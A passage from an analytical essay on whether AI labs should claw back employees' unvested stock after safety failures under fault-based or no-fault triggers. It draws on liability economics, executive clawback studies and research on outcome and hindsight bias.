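The table applies four triggers to them. The fault-based trigger requires negligence, the presumption covers everyone who worked on the test or approved the release, and the no-fault trigger covers all staff.

| Person | Fault-based | Responsibility | Presumed fault | No-fault |
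|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who followed the protocol | Keeps her stock | Keeps it, because she was not in charge of testing | Keeps it if her records show that she ran the tests properly | Loses stock |
| Manager who shortened the testing | Loses stock if a reasonable manager would not have cut the test | Loses stock, because testing was his area | Loses stock unless he can justify the cut | Loses stock |
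| Chief executive | Keeps his stock unless he should have asked how the test was done | Loses stock, because he was in charge of releases | Loses stock unless he shows that he checked with proper care | Loses stock |
| Speech researcher | Keeps his stock | Keeps it | Keeps it, because the presumption does not cover him | Loses stock |

The manager would probably lose stock under all four triggers, so the lab's choice matters mainly for the other three people, and most for the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive had told the manager that the release date could not slip, and neither man wrote it down. Under a fault-based trigger, the manager would lose his stock and the chief executive would keep his, even though the pressure came from the chief executive. The best argument for a responsibility trigger is that it would apply to both men without anyone having to prove the conversation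 took place.

The same trigger would also take the chief executive's stock if he had asked the right questions and the manager had lied to him. A lab could make a smaller cut for someone who was less to blame, as the PRA allows, but it would then have to investigate what he knew, which a responsibility trigger was supposed to avoid.

The evaluator may be at more risk of forfeiture than the table suggests. If she noticed that two weeks of tests had disappeared and told nobody, she could lose deferred pay under the British approach because she knew of a failure and didn't report it. A lab could reasonably want that, provided it had given her a way to report the failure to someone other than the manager who cut the tests.

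### Vague standards and selective use

People who want a fault requirement complain that responsibility is too vague a test. Banks have made a similar complaint. The PRA received twenty responses to its 2024 proposals, and three respondents questioned what "reasonable" meant in the new rule on seniority. Two asked how to decide on cuts for managers whose connection to the bad outcome was unclear, for example because markets or world politics had played a part. The PRA declined to add guidance, arguing that banks differ too much and need room to respond to events. It referred banks to what it had already written about the "reasonable steps" it expects of senior managers.

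That answer only partly helps. If a manager can keep his pay by showing that he took reasonable steps, the trigger is close to negligence, and the lab again has to decide what counted as reasonable care in a new field. If he can't, he loses pay simply for holding the job. The PRA's guidance supports both readings. One of its examples concerns a manager who failed to take adequate steps to control his team, while another passage covers senior staff merely because they set the bank's culture. A lab could be clearer by combining the two, for example by stating that the head of testing loses 20% of his unvested stock after a defined failure in testing, and the rest only if he was careless.

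Supporters of no-fault forfeiture worry instead that a flexible rule lets the board protect its friends. The 80% figure supports them. The new British rule requires a bank only to consider a cut, so a bank can comply without ever making one. The PRA also left banks to decide how serious an incident must be before they review who was accountable for it. The FCA's 2026 proposals would give investment firms that are not banks even more freedom by making malus and clawback optional, according to *FCA remuneration re-set from prescription to principle*, a note by the law firm DWF.

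A presumption can favour powerful people too, because the chief executive can afford better lawyers than the evaluator and can order his staff to prepare his defence.

Selective use would be harder to detect at a lab than at a bank. PRA staff could calculate that 80% figure because the banks they supervise have to show them how they adjust pay. A lab that spared its executives every time might never have to tell anyone. Labs could reduce the problem by making the cut automatic unless the directors vote against it, and by publishing how many senior and how many junior employees lost stock after each failure.

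Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to penalise careful people at all. Even a small cut would penalise the evaluator for following the protocol her manager gave her. She could at least have objected to it, which is more than the speech researcher could have done.

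## Which trigger does more to deter carelessness

A no-fault trigger would be easier to justify, despite taking careful employees' stock, if it prevented many more accidents than a fault-based one. Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, between negligence and strict liability. Their best-known comparison favours strict liability, but most of the assumptions it depends on don't hold for an employee.

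### Care and the amount of risky activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates a driver's decision about how carefully to drive from his decision about how many miles to drive. Both affect how many accidents happen. Either strict liability or negligence can make him careful. Under strict liability he pays whenever he injures a pedestrian, so he takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence he takes the care that the courts require, because he then owes nothing.

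Negligence and strict liability differ in how much they discourage driving. Careful drivers still hit people sometimes, and under negligence they don't pay for the harm. A careful driver will therefore take a trip even if it is worth less to him than the risk it creates for pedestrians. Under strict liability he would have to pay for any harm he caused, so he stays at home.

In a later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts this into symbols. Let z be the number of times someone does the risky thing, b(z) the benefit he gets from it, x what he spends on care each time, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. Under strict liability he chooses x and z to make this as large as possible:

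b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × h)

This is also the net benefit to society, so he makes the right choice on both. Under negligence he spends the required amount on care, x*, and then chooses z to maximise:

b(z) − z × x*

The expected harm has disappeared from his calculation, so he does the risky thing too often.

An AI lab faces the same two decisions: whether to test a model properly and whether to release it. Suppose proper testing costs $2 million, a properly tested model still has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a release is worth $8 million to the lab. Under negligence, the lab tests the model, releases it and expects to gain $6 million. Under strict liability, it must also count $10 million of expected harm, so it doesn't release the model because it would lose $4 million on average.

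In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) objects to courts reserving strict liability for uncommon activities. If courts accepted his view, they would remove one obstacle to applying strict liability to ordinary chatbots.

### Where employees differ from drivers

Strict liability restrains risky activity only if the person who pays also decides how much of it there is. A researcher who tests models doesn't control releases, but she has some say in how much she tests dangerous models. If she loses stock whenever a model she tested does harm, she can protect herself by moving to a safer project, leaving the lab with fewer people doing the work that prevents accidents. Shavell's main argument for strict liability therefore supports a no-fault trigger for executives who control releases but counts against one for testers.

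Shavell also assumes that people don't mind risk, that the legal system costs nothing to run, that courts can tell who took proper care, and that whoever caused the harm pays for all of it. The last assumption is the furthest from true in the researcher's case, because she can lose at most $3 million of unvested stock over a model that might do $1 billion of harm.

In his 2005 survey, Shavell considers people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Under strict liability they take too little care, because they weigh the cost of a precaution against what they own rather than against the harm. Negligence gives them a stronger incentive, because they risk everything they own if they fall just short of the required care and nothing if they meet it. They may therefore take full care, provided that they have enough to lose.

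Under a fault-based trigger, investigators can misjudge who was careful. If their mistakes are fairly small, Shavell finds, people tend to take more care than the standard requires, as a margin of safety. A lab might welcome that extra care in someone who tests whether its models could help make biological weapons. But if investigators can barely tell good work from bad, extra care hardly changes the verdict, so the trigger does little to encourage it.

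Negligence also gives people no reason to take precautions that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his mirror. For a tester, it might be the hours she spends trying to invent new attacks. Strict liability rewards even effort that nobody can measure, if that effort makes an accident less likely.

### The reward for care in dollars

Suppose a researcher could cut the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1% by doing extra testing. The testing would mean weeks of evening work and a smaller bonus because the release is late, a loss she values at $50,000. The lab can cancel all $3 million of her unvested stock.

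A no-fault trigger would cost her $60,000 on average if she skips the extra testing and $30,000 if she does it, so testing reduces her average loss by $30,000.

Under a fault-based trigger, the deterrent depends on how accurately investigators assign blame. Suppose that after an incident they catch 60% of careless researchers and wrongly blame 10% of careful ones. If the researcher skips the tests, she loses 2% × 60% × $3 million, or $36,000, on average. If she does them, she could still be wrongly blamed, so she loses 1% × 10% × $3 million, or $3,000, on average. Her reward for doing the tests is the difference, $33,000.

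| Trigger | Average loss if careless | Average loss if careful | Reward for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Fault-based, catching 55% | $33,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Fault-based, catching 60% | $36,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |
| Fault-based, never mistaken | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The two triggers deter carelessness equally when investigators catch 55% of careless researchers. Neither the $30,000 nor the $33,000 covers the $50,000 cost of the extra testing, so a researcher who thought only about money would skip it. If investigators wrongly blamed 10% of careful researchers, they would have to catch about 88% of careless ones for the fault-based trigger to cover that cost. With $3 million at stake, the no-fault trigger can't cover it however accurate the investigators are, because it doesn't use their findings.

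More generally, let p₀ be the chance of an incident if she is careless and p₁ the chance if she is careful. Let c be the share of careless people whom investigators catch and w the share of careful people whom they wrongly blame. The fault-based trigger gives the larger reward when:

(1 − c) / (1 − w) < p₁ / p₀

In the example, p₁/p₀ is one half. If the extra testing cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%, the ratio would be one tenth, and investigators would have to catch more than 91% of careless researchers for the fault-based trigger to deter carelessness better than the no-fault trigger. When careful work prevents nearly all accidents, an accident is strong evidence of carelessness, as the informativeness principle implies, and an investigation that often clears careless researchers only weakens the penalty.

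These sums treat every dollar as equally important to her, which is unrealistic when she could lose $3 million of her $4 million. Economists often assume instead that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. That makes the possible loss much worse for her and raises the rewards to about $54,000 under the no-fault trigger and $60,000 under the fault-based one, in each case just enough to cover the cost. The fault-based trigger still does slightly better, but whether either reward is large enough depends on how much she minds risk and whether she thinks about a 2% chance at all.

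The lab can also reduce what the extra tests cost her. If it gave her time for them and didn't cut her bonus for a late release, her cost might fall from $50,000 to $20,000, and either trigger would be enough to deter carelessness. The testing is certainly worth paying for, because if an incident would do $1 billion of harm, cutting its chance by one percentage point prevents $10 million of harm on average.

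### When one person hardly changes the risk

Most people at a lab have much less influence over an incident than this researcher. If an employee's care lowers the risk from 2% to 1.995%, being careful saves them only $150 on average under the no-fault trigger. Colleagues might watch one another more closely, but an employee also has little to gain by correcting someone whose care affects the risk just as slightly.

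Under the fault-based trigger, the same employee would still gain about $30,000 by being careful. This is because investigators examine everyone's work after an incident, whatever its cause, and a careless employee has a 60% chance of losing her stock even if her carelessness made almost no difference.

That result depends on how the lab writes the terms. If the lab had to prove that the employee's carelessness caused the incident, her reward would fall back to at most $150. A lab that wants to deter small failures of care should therefore penalise the breach itself. Staff might reasonably object to losing $3 million over a skipped check that had nothing to do with the harm, so the lab would probably need a smaller penalty for such cases.

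### Strong and weak clawbacks

Research on executive pay offers some evidence about behaviour, but it mostly compares strict policies with lenient ones, rather than fault-based triggers with no-fault ones. In *Not all clawbacks are the same*, Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018) collected 4,464 yearly records of voluntary clawback policies at 1,534 non-financial American companies from 2007 to 2013. They scored each policy from 0 to 5 by the pay and employees it covered, whether recovery was mandatory, how many years it reached back, and what triggered it. Policies that didn't require proof of misconduct scored higher.

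The study counted a policy as strong if it scored above that year's median. It paired 249 companies that adopted strong policies with 249 similar companies that adopted weak ones, and compared how each group changed after adoption.

| Share of company-years | Strong policy, before | Strong policy, after | Weak policy, before | Weak policy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that the company later had to correct | 10.7% | 4.5% | 12.2% | 14.5% |
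| First year of an error that led to a restatement | 4.9% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Chief executive left | 12.0% | 8.1% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

After adjusting for other differences between the companies, Erkens and colleagues estimate that a strong policy lowered the chance of faulty accounts by 10.2 percentage points relative to a weak one, and the chance that the chief executive left by 4.0 points. The two results are consistent, because companies often replace their leaders after a restatement. Companies with weak policies did no better than companies with none.

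The pay results make it harder to credit the clawback itself. Chief executives under strong policies saw their total pay fall by 17.5% relative to that of chief executives under weak ones, and their incentive pay fell by 23.9%. They should have wanted more pay, not less, because they could lose money over other people's errors. The paper's explanation is that companies adopted strong clawbacks together with other reforms, such as closer board supervision and better internal controls, which made errors less likely and the clawback less of a threat. Those reforms may therefore account for much of the apparent effect of strong clawbacks.

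These figures also don't show whether dropping the misconduct requirement helped. Dropping it was one part of one of the five scores, and a company could have a strong policy without doing so. The study gives a lab good reason to avoid a discretionary policy that it never expects to use, but much less reason to choose a no-fault trigger over a strict fault-based one.

### What happened when no-fault recovery became mandatory

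Rule 10D-1, the SEC's no-fault rule for accounting errors, comes closer to testing the trigger itself. *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) examined share prices around the SEC's announcement of its proposed rule. Companies without clawbacks gained 0.6% more than the market's movements would explain. Companies that already had them showed no significant gain, although the proposal was much stricter than many of their policies.

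For a company worth $10 billion, a gain of 0.6% is $60 million, far more than it would usually recover from its executives. Investors presumably expected better management or more reliable accounts. The gains were largest at companies with powerful managers, where a board might be reluctant to act without the rule. According to the Weinberg Center's *More Exciting Scholarship from Professor Mahmudi*, fast-growing companies that spend heavily on research may benefit less, because the rule could discourage risk-taking and innovation. AI labs fit that description. But shareholders' gains are a poor measure of safety, and a lab that adopts a safety trigger wants to discourage some kinds of risk-taking.

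A working paper by Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger uses data from 2019 to 2024 to examine what companies did after the SEC adopted the rule, according to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). Companies that had no clawback before the rule hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner. They didn't raise chief executives' pay or make it depend less on performance.

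The comparison group in University at Buffalo School of Management's *Federal regulation makes companies more honest* (2025) was companies that had already adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Those companies also had to meet the new no-fault standard, so the study mostly measures the effect of getting a clawback policy for the first time. A fault-based policy might have had a similar effect.

It is also too early to say whether the rule has reduced accounting errors, because restatements often take years to appear. Only a few companies have reported recoveries. Macy's, the department store chain, took back $600,000 of executive bonuses in April 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs over three years.

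Even so, the hiring of accountants gives some support to no-fault triggers at the top of a lab. An executive who might lose pay over someone else's mistake can spend the company's money to prevent it. The head of a lab could hire more testers or give them more time. A researcher has no such budget, so she would have fewer ways to respond to the same threat.

### Malus in the laboratory

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on malus by Bank of England staff and an academic colleague. Participants chose investments for an imaginary bank and were paid real bonuses. One group earned a bonus in proportion to the return. A second had the same bonus, but capped. A third, the malus group, received its bonus only if the investment didn't fail in the following period.

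The malus had a no-fault trigger, because a participant whose investment failed lost the bonus however sensible her choice had been. The malus group chose high-risk investments less often than the group with the plain proportional bonus, and worked about as hard. In a task where participants could do arithmetic to reveal more investment options, 7% of the malus group attempted no sums, compared with 9% of the proportional group and nearly 20% of the group with the cap.

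When participants had to reach a high performance target to earn any bonus, all three groups took much more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus also had much less effect when bonuses depended on beating other participants. AI labs compete to release the best model, and a lab that pays its staff for beating a rival's test scores could undo much of its safety trigger's effect.

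The second experiment also gives some support to team penalties. Participants took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss.

Participants in both experiments picked their level of risk from a short list, which made a no-fault trigger easy to respond to. This is roughly the position of an executive deciding whether to release a model, but not of a tester who must guess which of a thousand possible attacks will matter. The sums at stake were also small, and people may behave differently when they could lose most of their wealth.

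### Carelessness that the trigger doesn't cover

People can respond to a penalty by changing whatever it measures. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied two ways of making profits look better. One is to adjust accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. The other is to change the business, for example by cutting research spending just before the end of the year. Only the first is likely to lead to a restatement.

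The D&O Diary's *Executive compensation: do clawbacks lead to certain types of earnings manipulation?* (2015) describes a study in which Chan and colleagues matched companies that adopted clawbacks in the five years before the Dodd-Frank Act with an equal number of similar companies that did not. They found that after adopting clawbacks, certain companies manipulated their accounting estimates less and their real spending more. These companies' accounts looked more reliable, but shareholders may have been worse off, because cancelling a research project can cost a company more than an optimistic estimate.

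Lab employees may respond to a fault-based trigger in the same way. If a researcher can lose her stock for misreporting a test, she will report it accurately, but she may choose a test that the model is likely to pass. A no-fault trigger is harder to avoid this way, because an easy test doesn't make the model less dangerous. This advantage is small, though, for anyone whose work hardly changes the risk.

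The lab's managers may change their behaviour too. Remesal (2024), in *Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay*, tests a theory in which strong enforcement makes a board confident of recovering undeserved bonuses, so it bases more of an executive's pay on short-term results. The executive then has more to gain by manipulating those results, which partly offsets the threat of the clawback and in theory can outweigh it, so that manipulation increases. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* describes another model in which a manager manipulates the accounts under a strong clawback but would have been honest under a weak one.

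Remesal used the spread of clawback policies among companies with the same institutional investors to separate the effect of clawbacks from the characteristics of the companies that adopt them. Adoption reduced manipulation overall, but companies with signs of strong enforcement, such as more independent directors, also moved pay towards the short term, which offset some of the benefit.

A lab's managers could easily make the mistake of trusting the forfeiture rule to prevent rushed releases and therefore offering larger bonuses for meeting deadlines. In the earlier calculation, a $30,000 bonus that the researcher could earn only by skipping the extra tests would cancel the whole reward from the no-fault trigger.

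### Hiding a failure

Forfeiture also gives people a reason to deny that a failure has happened. CFO magazine reported an experiment by the accounting researcher Jonathan Pyzoha on how 112 finance chiefs, controllers and treasurers from listed companies respond after an error has been found. According to Posner's summary of the study, those with substantial incentive pay were more likely to resist their auditors' advice to restate the accounts if their company had a clawback policy. They resisted more when the auditors were less competent.

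Fewer restatements could therefore mean better accounts or more successful resistance to restating. Erkens and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by checking measures that don't depend on restatements. Companies with strong policies reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls and paid lower audit fees than companies with weak policies. Erkens and colleagues took the lower fees as a sign that auditors saw less risk. This is fairly reassuring, although audit fees are open to more than one reading, since Dambra and his co-authors treat higher fees as a sign that companies were buying more scrutiny.

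Another experiment, reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2019), found that penalties can make people work harder but also tend to make them exaggerate or falsify their results. This is a serious problem for a lab, which can often fix a flaw in a model if it learns of the flaw in time, but can't if its staff conceal it.

Whether a trigger encourages concealment depends heavily on the event that sets it off. Consider again the tester who discovers a flaw in her test a month after the release. If she reports it, the lab fixes the model and nobody is hurt. If she keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance of serious harm, and the flaw comes to light only if that harm happens. Under each trigger, forfeiture takes all $3 million of her deferred pay. Under a fault-based trigger, any report leads to an investigation with the same error rates as before, and investigators treat a tester who kept quiet as careless.

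| Terms of the award | Average loss if she reports | Average loss if she keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault, after serious harm only | $0 | $150,000 |
| No-fault, after harm or any breach of safety rules | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Fault-based, and her original work was careful | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Fault-based, and her original work was careless | $1.8 million | $90,000 |
| Fault-based, with no forfeiture after a prompt report | $0 | $90,000 |

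If a no-fault trigger applies only after serious harm, a tester who finds a flaw has a good reason to report it, because reporting is the best way to save her stock. If the lab extends the trigger to breaches of its own rules, perhaps to cover near misses, she would lose stock for reporting a breach. Under the fault-based trigger, even a careful tester is better off keeping quiet, because investigators wrongly blame one careful person in ten. The lab can remove this incentive to keep quiet by sparing anyone who reports promptly. Some careless people would then escape a penalty, but the lab would usually gain more from learning about the flaw.

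The executives in Pyzoha's study also had a say in whether the event that would cost them money had officially happened. A chief executive who could lose stock after a safety failure shouldn't decide whether an incident counts as one. The finding about weaker auditors suggests that whoever decides needs enough technical skill to withstand the executive's arguments.

### Rare harms far larger than any forfeiture

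The evidence from accounting applies only partly to AI disasters. The companies that Erkens and colleagues studied had faulty accounts in roughly one year out of nine before they adopted a clawback, so the researchers could see whether errors became less common. If ten labs adopted a trigger that cut each one's annual risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, together they would have one fewer disaster in ten years on average. Nobody could tell from such a small difference whether the trigger had worked, so the labs would have to judge it by near misses and the quality of their testing.

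The amount of an accounting clawback also matches what the executive was overpaid, while the amount forfeited after an AI disaster is unrelated to the harm. Even to offset the $50,000 that extra testing costs the researcher in the simple calculation, the no-fault trigger would have to put $5 million at risk, which is more than she owns.

The largest disasters would also destroy the value of the stock. After a 40% fall in the share price, forfeiture could take only $1.8 million from the researcher. The fall in the price would supply $12,000 of the $30,000 reward for care, and the trigger would supply the other $18,000. If the lab collapsed, the fall in the price would supply the whole $30,000 and the no-fault trigger would add nothing. A fault-based trigger that applied only after the disaster would also add nothing.

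A lab can avoid this problem by penalising the careless act before any harm occurs, as Boeing's safety clause allows. Shavell makes a similar point about polluters. A company with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million of damage, but it can pay $10,000 in advance for creating a 1% chance of it.

The random checks that Holmström suggested would let a lab do the same with deferred pay. Suppose outside experts re-examine one test in twenty and, like the investigators in the earlier example, catch 60% of careless researchers and wrongly blame 10% of careful ones. Carelessness then costs the researcher $90,000 on average, and careful work costs her $15,000. Care therefore saves her $75,000, which is more than twice what it saves her under either trigger when the lab waits for an incident, and more than covers the cost of the extra testing. The lab could reduce the penalty to $2 million and still match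 that cost.

This works only with a fault-based trigger, because no harmful event has happened yet. For work that outside experts can't judge reliably, the lab can rely less on pay. Shavell explains that holding employers liable for their employees' accidents can be useful because employers can supervise and train their employees and buy safer equipment. Similarly, a lab can schedule the extra weeks of testing itself, pay the researcher for them, and refuse to release the model until someone else confirms that she did the tests.

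## Whether no-fault forfeiture is seen as fair

The two triggers don't differ enough in how well they deter carelessness for a lab to ignore whether its staff think the rule is fair. Employees who object to a forfeiture may think that the person didn't deserve to lose the money, that she never agreed to the risk, or that the lab reached its decision badly. One of these complaints can be justified when another isn't. A tester who knowingly signed off a broken test deserves to lose stock, but the lab would still treat her unfairly if it refused to hear her side. A careful tester doesn't deserve to lose anything, but she has less to complain about if she accepted the risk in return for higher pay.

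### Two researchers who took the same care

Suppose two researchers each test a model before its release. They follow the same protocol with equal care, both models pass, and each model still has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. One model then helps a user make a weapon, while the other never hurts anyone. If a no-fault trigger covers testers, the researcher who tested the harmful model loses $3 million and the other loses nothing.

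Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases where people judge someone partly by things she couldn't control. Many people find it obvious that they shouldn't do this, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) gives the example of a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. Nagel compares judging people by results they didn't control to strict liability, which he thinks may have legal uses but makes little sense in morality.

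Supporters of no-fault forfeiture can reply that taking an employee's stock doesn't have to be a judgment on her. In an essay that Information Philosopher reproduces, the philosopher Bernard Williams held that a blameless driver who kills a child rightly feels "agent-regret", which a bystander doesn't, and may want to make amends. He also accepted that someone who accidentally causes damage can sometimes fairly bear the cost, because otherwise the victim would have to. A researcher might therefore owe something for harm she helped to cause, even if nobody should blame her.

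But when a lab cancels stock, the victims receive nothing, and the other shareholders own slightly more of the company. The lab could give the stock to the victims, but it could compensate them just as well from its own money or its insurance. Williams's argument also applies only to people who helped cause the harm, so it gives the lab no reason to take stock from the billing engineer.

### Careless people who get away with it

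A fault requirement protects careful researchers, but which careless people forfeit their pay still depends on luck. In another of Nagel's examples, a driver has forgotten to have his brakes checked. If he never has to stop suddenly, he has only a little to reproach himself for. But if a child runs into the road and dies partly because of the bad brakes, he blames himself for the death, even though he was no more negligent.

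Suppose both researchers skipped a required test. If the lab investigates only after harm, the one whose model caused the harm loses $3 million, and the other might get a bonus for finishing early. The law often ties penalties to outcomes too. American courts generally punish murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code, recommends equal punishment for some attempts and completed crimes.

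In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis explored a defence of this practice, in which everyone who attempts a murder is seen as entering a lottery with the same chance of the heavier sentence. The two careless researchers likewise ran the same risk of forfeiture, so the lab treated them equally before anyone knew what would happen. A supporter of no-fault forfeiture might make the same argument about two careful researchers, who also run equal risks, but it is much weaker there. The lottery only decided the size of a penalty that the careless researchers already deserved, and the careful ones had done nothing to deserve a penalty at all.

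A lab could reduce the role of luck by penalising every skipped test it discovers, whether or not harm follows, as Boeing's safety clause and random checks allow. But the size of the penalty would be hard to set. Most employees would probably think $3 million far too much for a skipped test that hurt nobody, yet some of them would accept it if the same skipped test had led to sixty injuries.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

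Fault-based forfeiture also relies on people judging a researcher's work fairly when they know it ended in disaster. Psychologists have found that this is difficult even for people who have all the relevant facts.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with an operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated two versions of the case, placed well apart in a list of fifteen. Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed the man, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

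Baron and Hershey questioned eight students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but all seven had let outcomes affect theirs. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcomes.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The differences were larger than in the original study.

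| Average rating of the decision to operate | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, doctor decided | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decided | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, doctor decided | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 |

A doctor who decides for a patient is closer to a researcher whose test protects the public. In both studies, people judged the doctor more harshly than the patient when the outcome was bad.

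*Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome for Decisions* reports an experiment that even more closely resembles a decision about releasing a model. A dam manager had to choose whether to hold back or release excess water. The experimenters varied the forecast, which made his choice sensible or foolish, and separately varied whether heavy rain fell. People's opinion of him depended on the rain as well as the forecast.

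Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes good evidence. If a judge doesn't know what the doctor knew, a patient's death is a reason to suspect that the doctor overlooked something. Holmström's reasoning is the same, and a lab's investigators can properly use it when the records are incomplete. But the experiments show that people also count the outcome against someone when it gives them no new information.

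The replication also found, less expectedly, that only 44 participants said outcomes shouldn't count. The average answer on a five-point scale was well above four. Even those 44 rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most ordinary people, then, may not share the philosophers' Control Principle, at least when they judge how good a decision was. This gives supporters of no-fault forfeiture some reason to think the public would accept it. It is much weaker evidence that employees would, since the participants had nothing to lose and the question wasn't about taking anyone's pay.

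### What a panel thinks it would have known

A panel deciding whether a researcher was negligent must judge how likely the harm looked beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how well people can do this. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some estimated the chances of four possible endings without being told which was true. Others were first told that one of these was true, and Fischhoff varied which one from group to group.

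In one version of Fischhoff's experiment, people who hadn't been told how a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while people who had been told that the British won put it at 57%. People told that the Gurkhas won gave that result a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who hadn't been told the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and knowing the ending made it seem more probable in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they hadn't been told the ending, and they still overestimated how much they would have known. A lab therefore can't remove this bias just by instructing its panel to ignore the disaster.

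On average, learning how an event ended roughly doubled the odds people gave that ending. A change of that size could easily make a reasonable decision look negligent. Suppose another week of testing would cost the lab $15 million in delay and cut the chance of $1 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. The week would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so a manager who weighs only these sums can reasonably skip it. If a panel reviewing the decision after the disaster thinks the risks were 4% and 2%, the week seems to have been worth $20 million, and the manager looks careless.

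FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Two lesser-known attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. These failures make it hard to say how far off a panel's estimate would be, but they don't show that a panel would be immune to hindsight bias, which other researchers have found in many settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases.

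*Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) attributes a criminal conviction in Italy to hindsight. In October 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Hindsight may not explain the whole verdict, because prosecutors had accused the group of falsely reassuring people as well as failing to predict the earthquake. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists and shortened the official's sentence. A researcher facing a $3 million forfeiture would also want the chance to appeal.

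A lab can also hide the outcome from the people who judge the work. It could remove the names from the researcher's test records, mix those records with others from several harmless releases, and ask outside experts which tests fell below a reasonable standard. This would work for a small incident, but after a disaster that made the news, the experts would probably recognise the model within minutes. A lab that expected this could require recklessness instead of negligence for forfeiture, because evidence that someone knew of a serious risk, such as a message sent before the release, depends less on anyone's estimate of how likely the harm was.

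Hindsight makes a fault-based trigger worse at sparing careful people, but such a trigger still spares more of them than a no-fault one does. Suppose ten careful researchers each have a model that does harm. If investigators wrongly blame 10% of careful people, one of the ten loses her stock. If hindsight triples that error, three do. Under a no-fault trigger, all ten lose it. But when a lab wrongly blames someone under a fault-based trigger, it also declares her negligent, and future employers may hear of it. A researcher might well prefer losing $300,000 under a no-fault trigger, without being accused of anything, to losing $3 million and her reputation.

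### Penalising people for the roll of a die

*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) studied how people allocate money, whereas the medical experiments only asked for ratings. It recruited 554 students, 304 of them for the main experiment. One student, the agent, chose between a certain payment and a lottery on behalf of another, the principal. The experimenters then rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone to settle the lottery. Afterward, the principal divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a randomly chosen third person, and could leave some unspent.

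When the agent had chosen the certain payment, the die roll didn't affect what the principal received, but principals still gave the agent $1.67 less if the roll showed that the lottery would have paid out. When the agent had chosen the lottery, principals gave $4.42 less after a loss than after a win, even when Gurdal and colleagues adjusted for the money the principal had won. When principals gave the agent less, they gave the third person more, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the smaller payments.

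Principals also rewarded good choices. For each extra dollar of expected value, the average amount a choice would pay over many rolls, the agent received about 49 cents more. In two further versions, principals had to give up some of their own money to pay the agent. They still penalised an agent who had chosen the certain payment when the lottery would have won, but the penalties were smaller, at $0.79 and $1.07.

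Gurdal and colleagues think people carry over from ordinary jobs a habit of blaming others for bad results, because in those jobs a bad result is some evidence of carelessness. In economic theory, an employer should pay less after a bad result even when it is sure the employee did her best, because the prospect of losing pay is part of why she did. The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?*, a summary of the research, draws the "dismal lesson" that people may sometimes have to hold others responsible for events they know the others can't control.

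That lesson supports a no-fault trigger for a researcher whose care affects the risk. She might accept losing pay without being at fault as part of an incentive that works, as a careful driver accepts paying the deductible on her insurance. The lesson doesn't support the trigger for a billing engineer, whose effort has no more influence on a model's behaviour than the agents had on the die. The experiment also shows only that the people handing out money were willing to penalise bad luck. It doesn't show whether the agents thought this was fair, which is what a lab would have to worry about.

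### A hearing and an explanation

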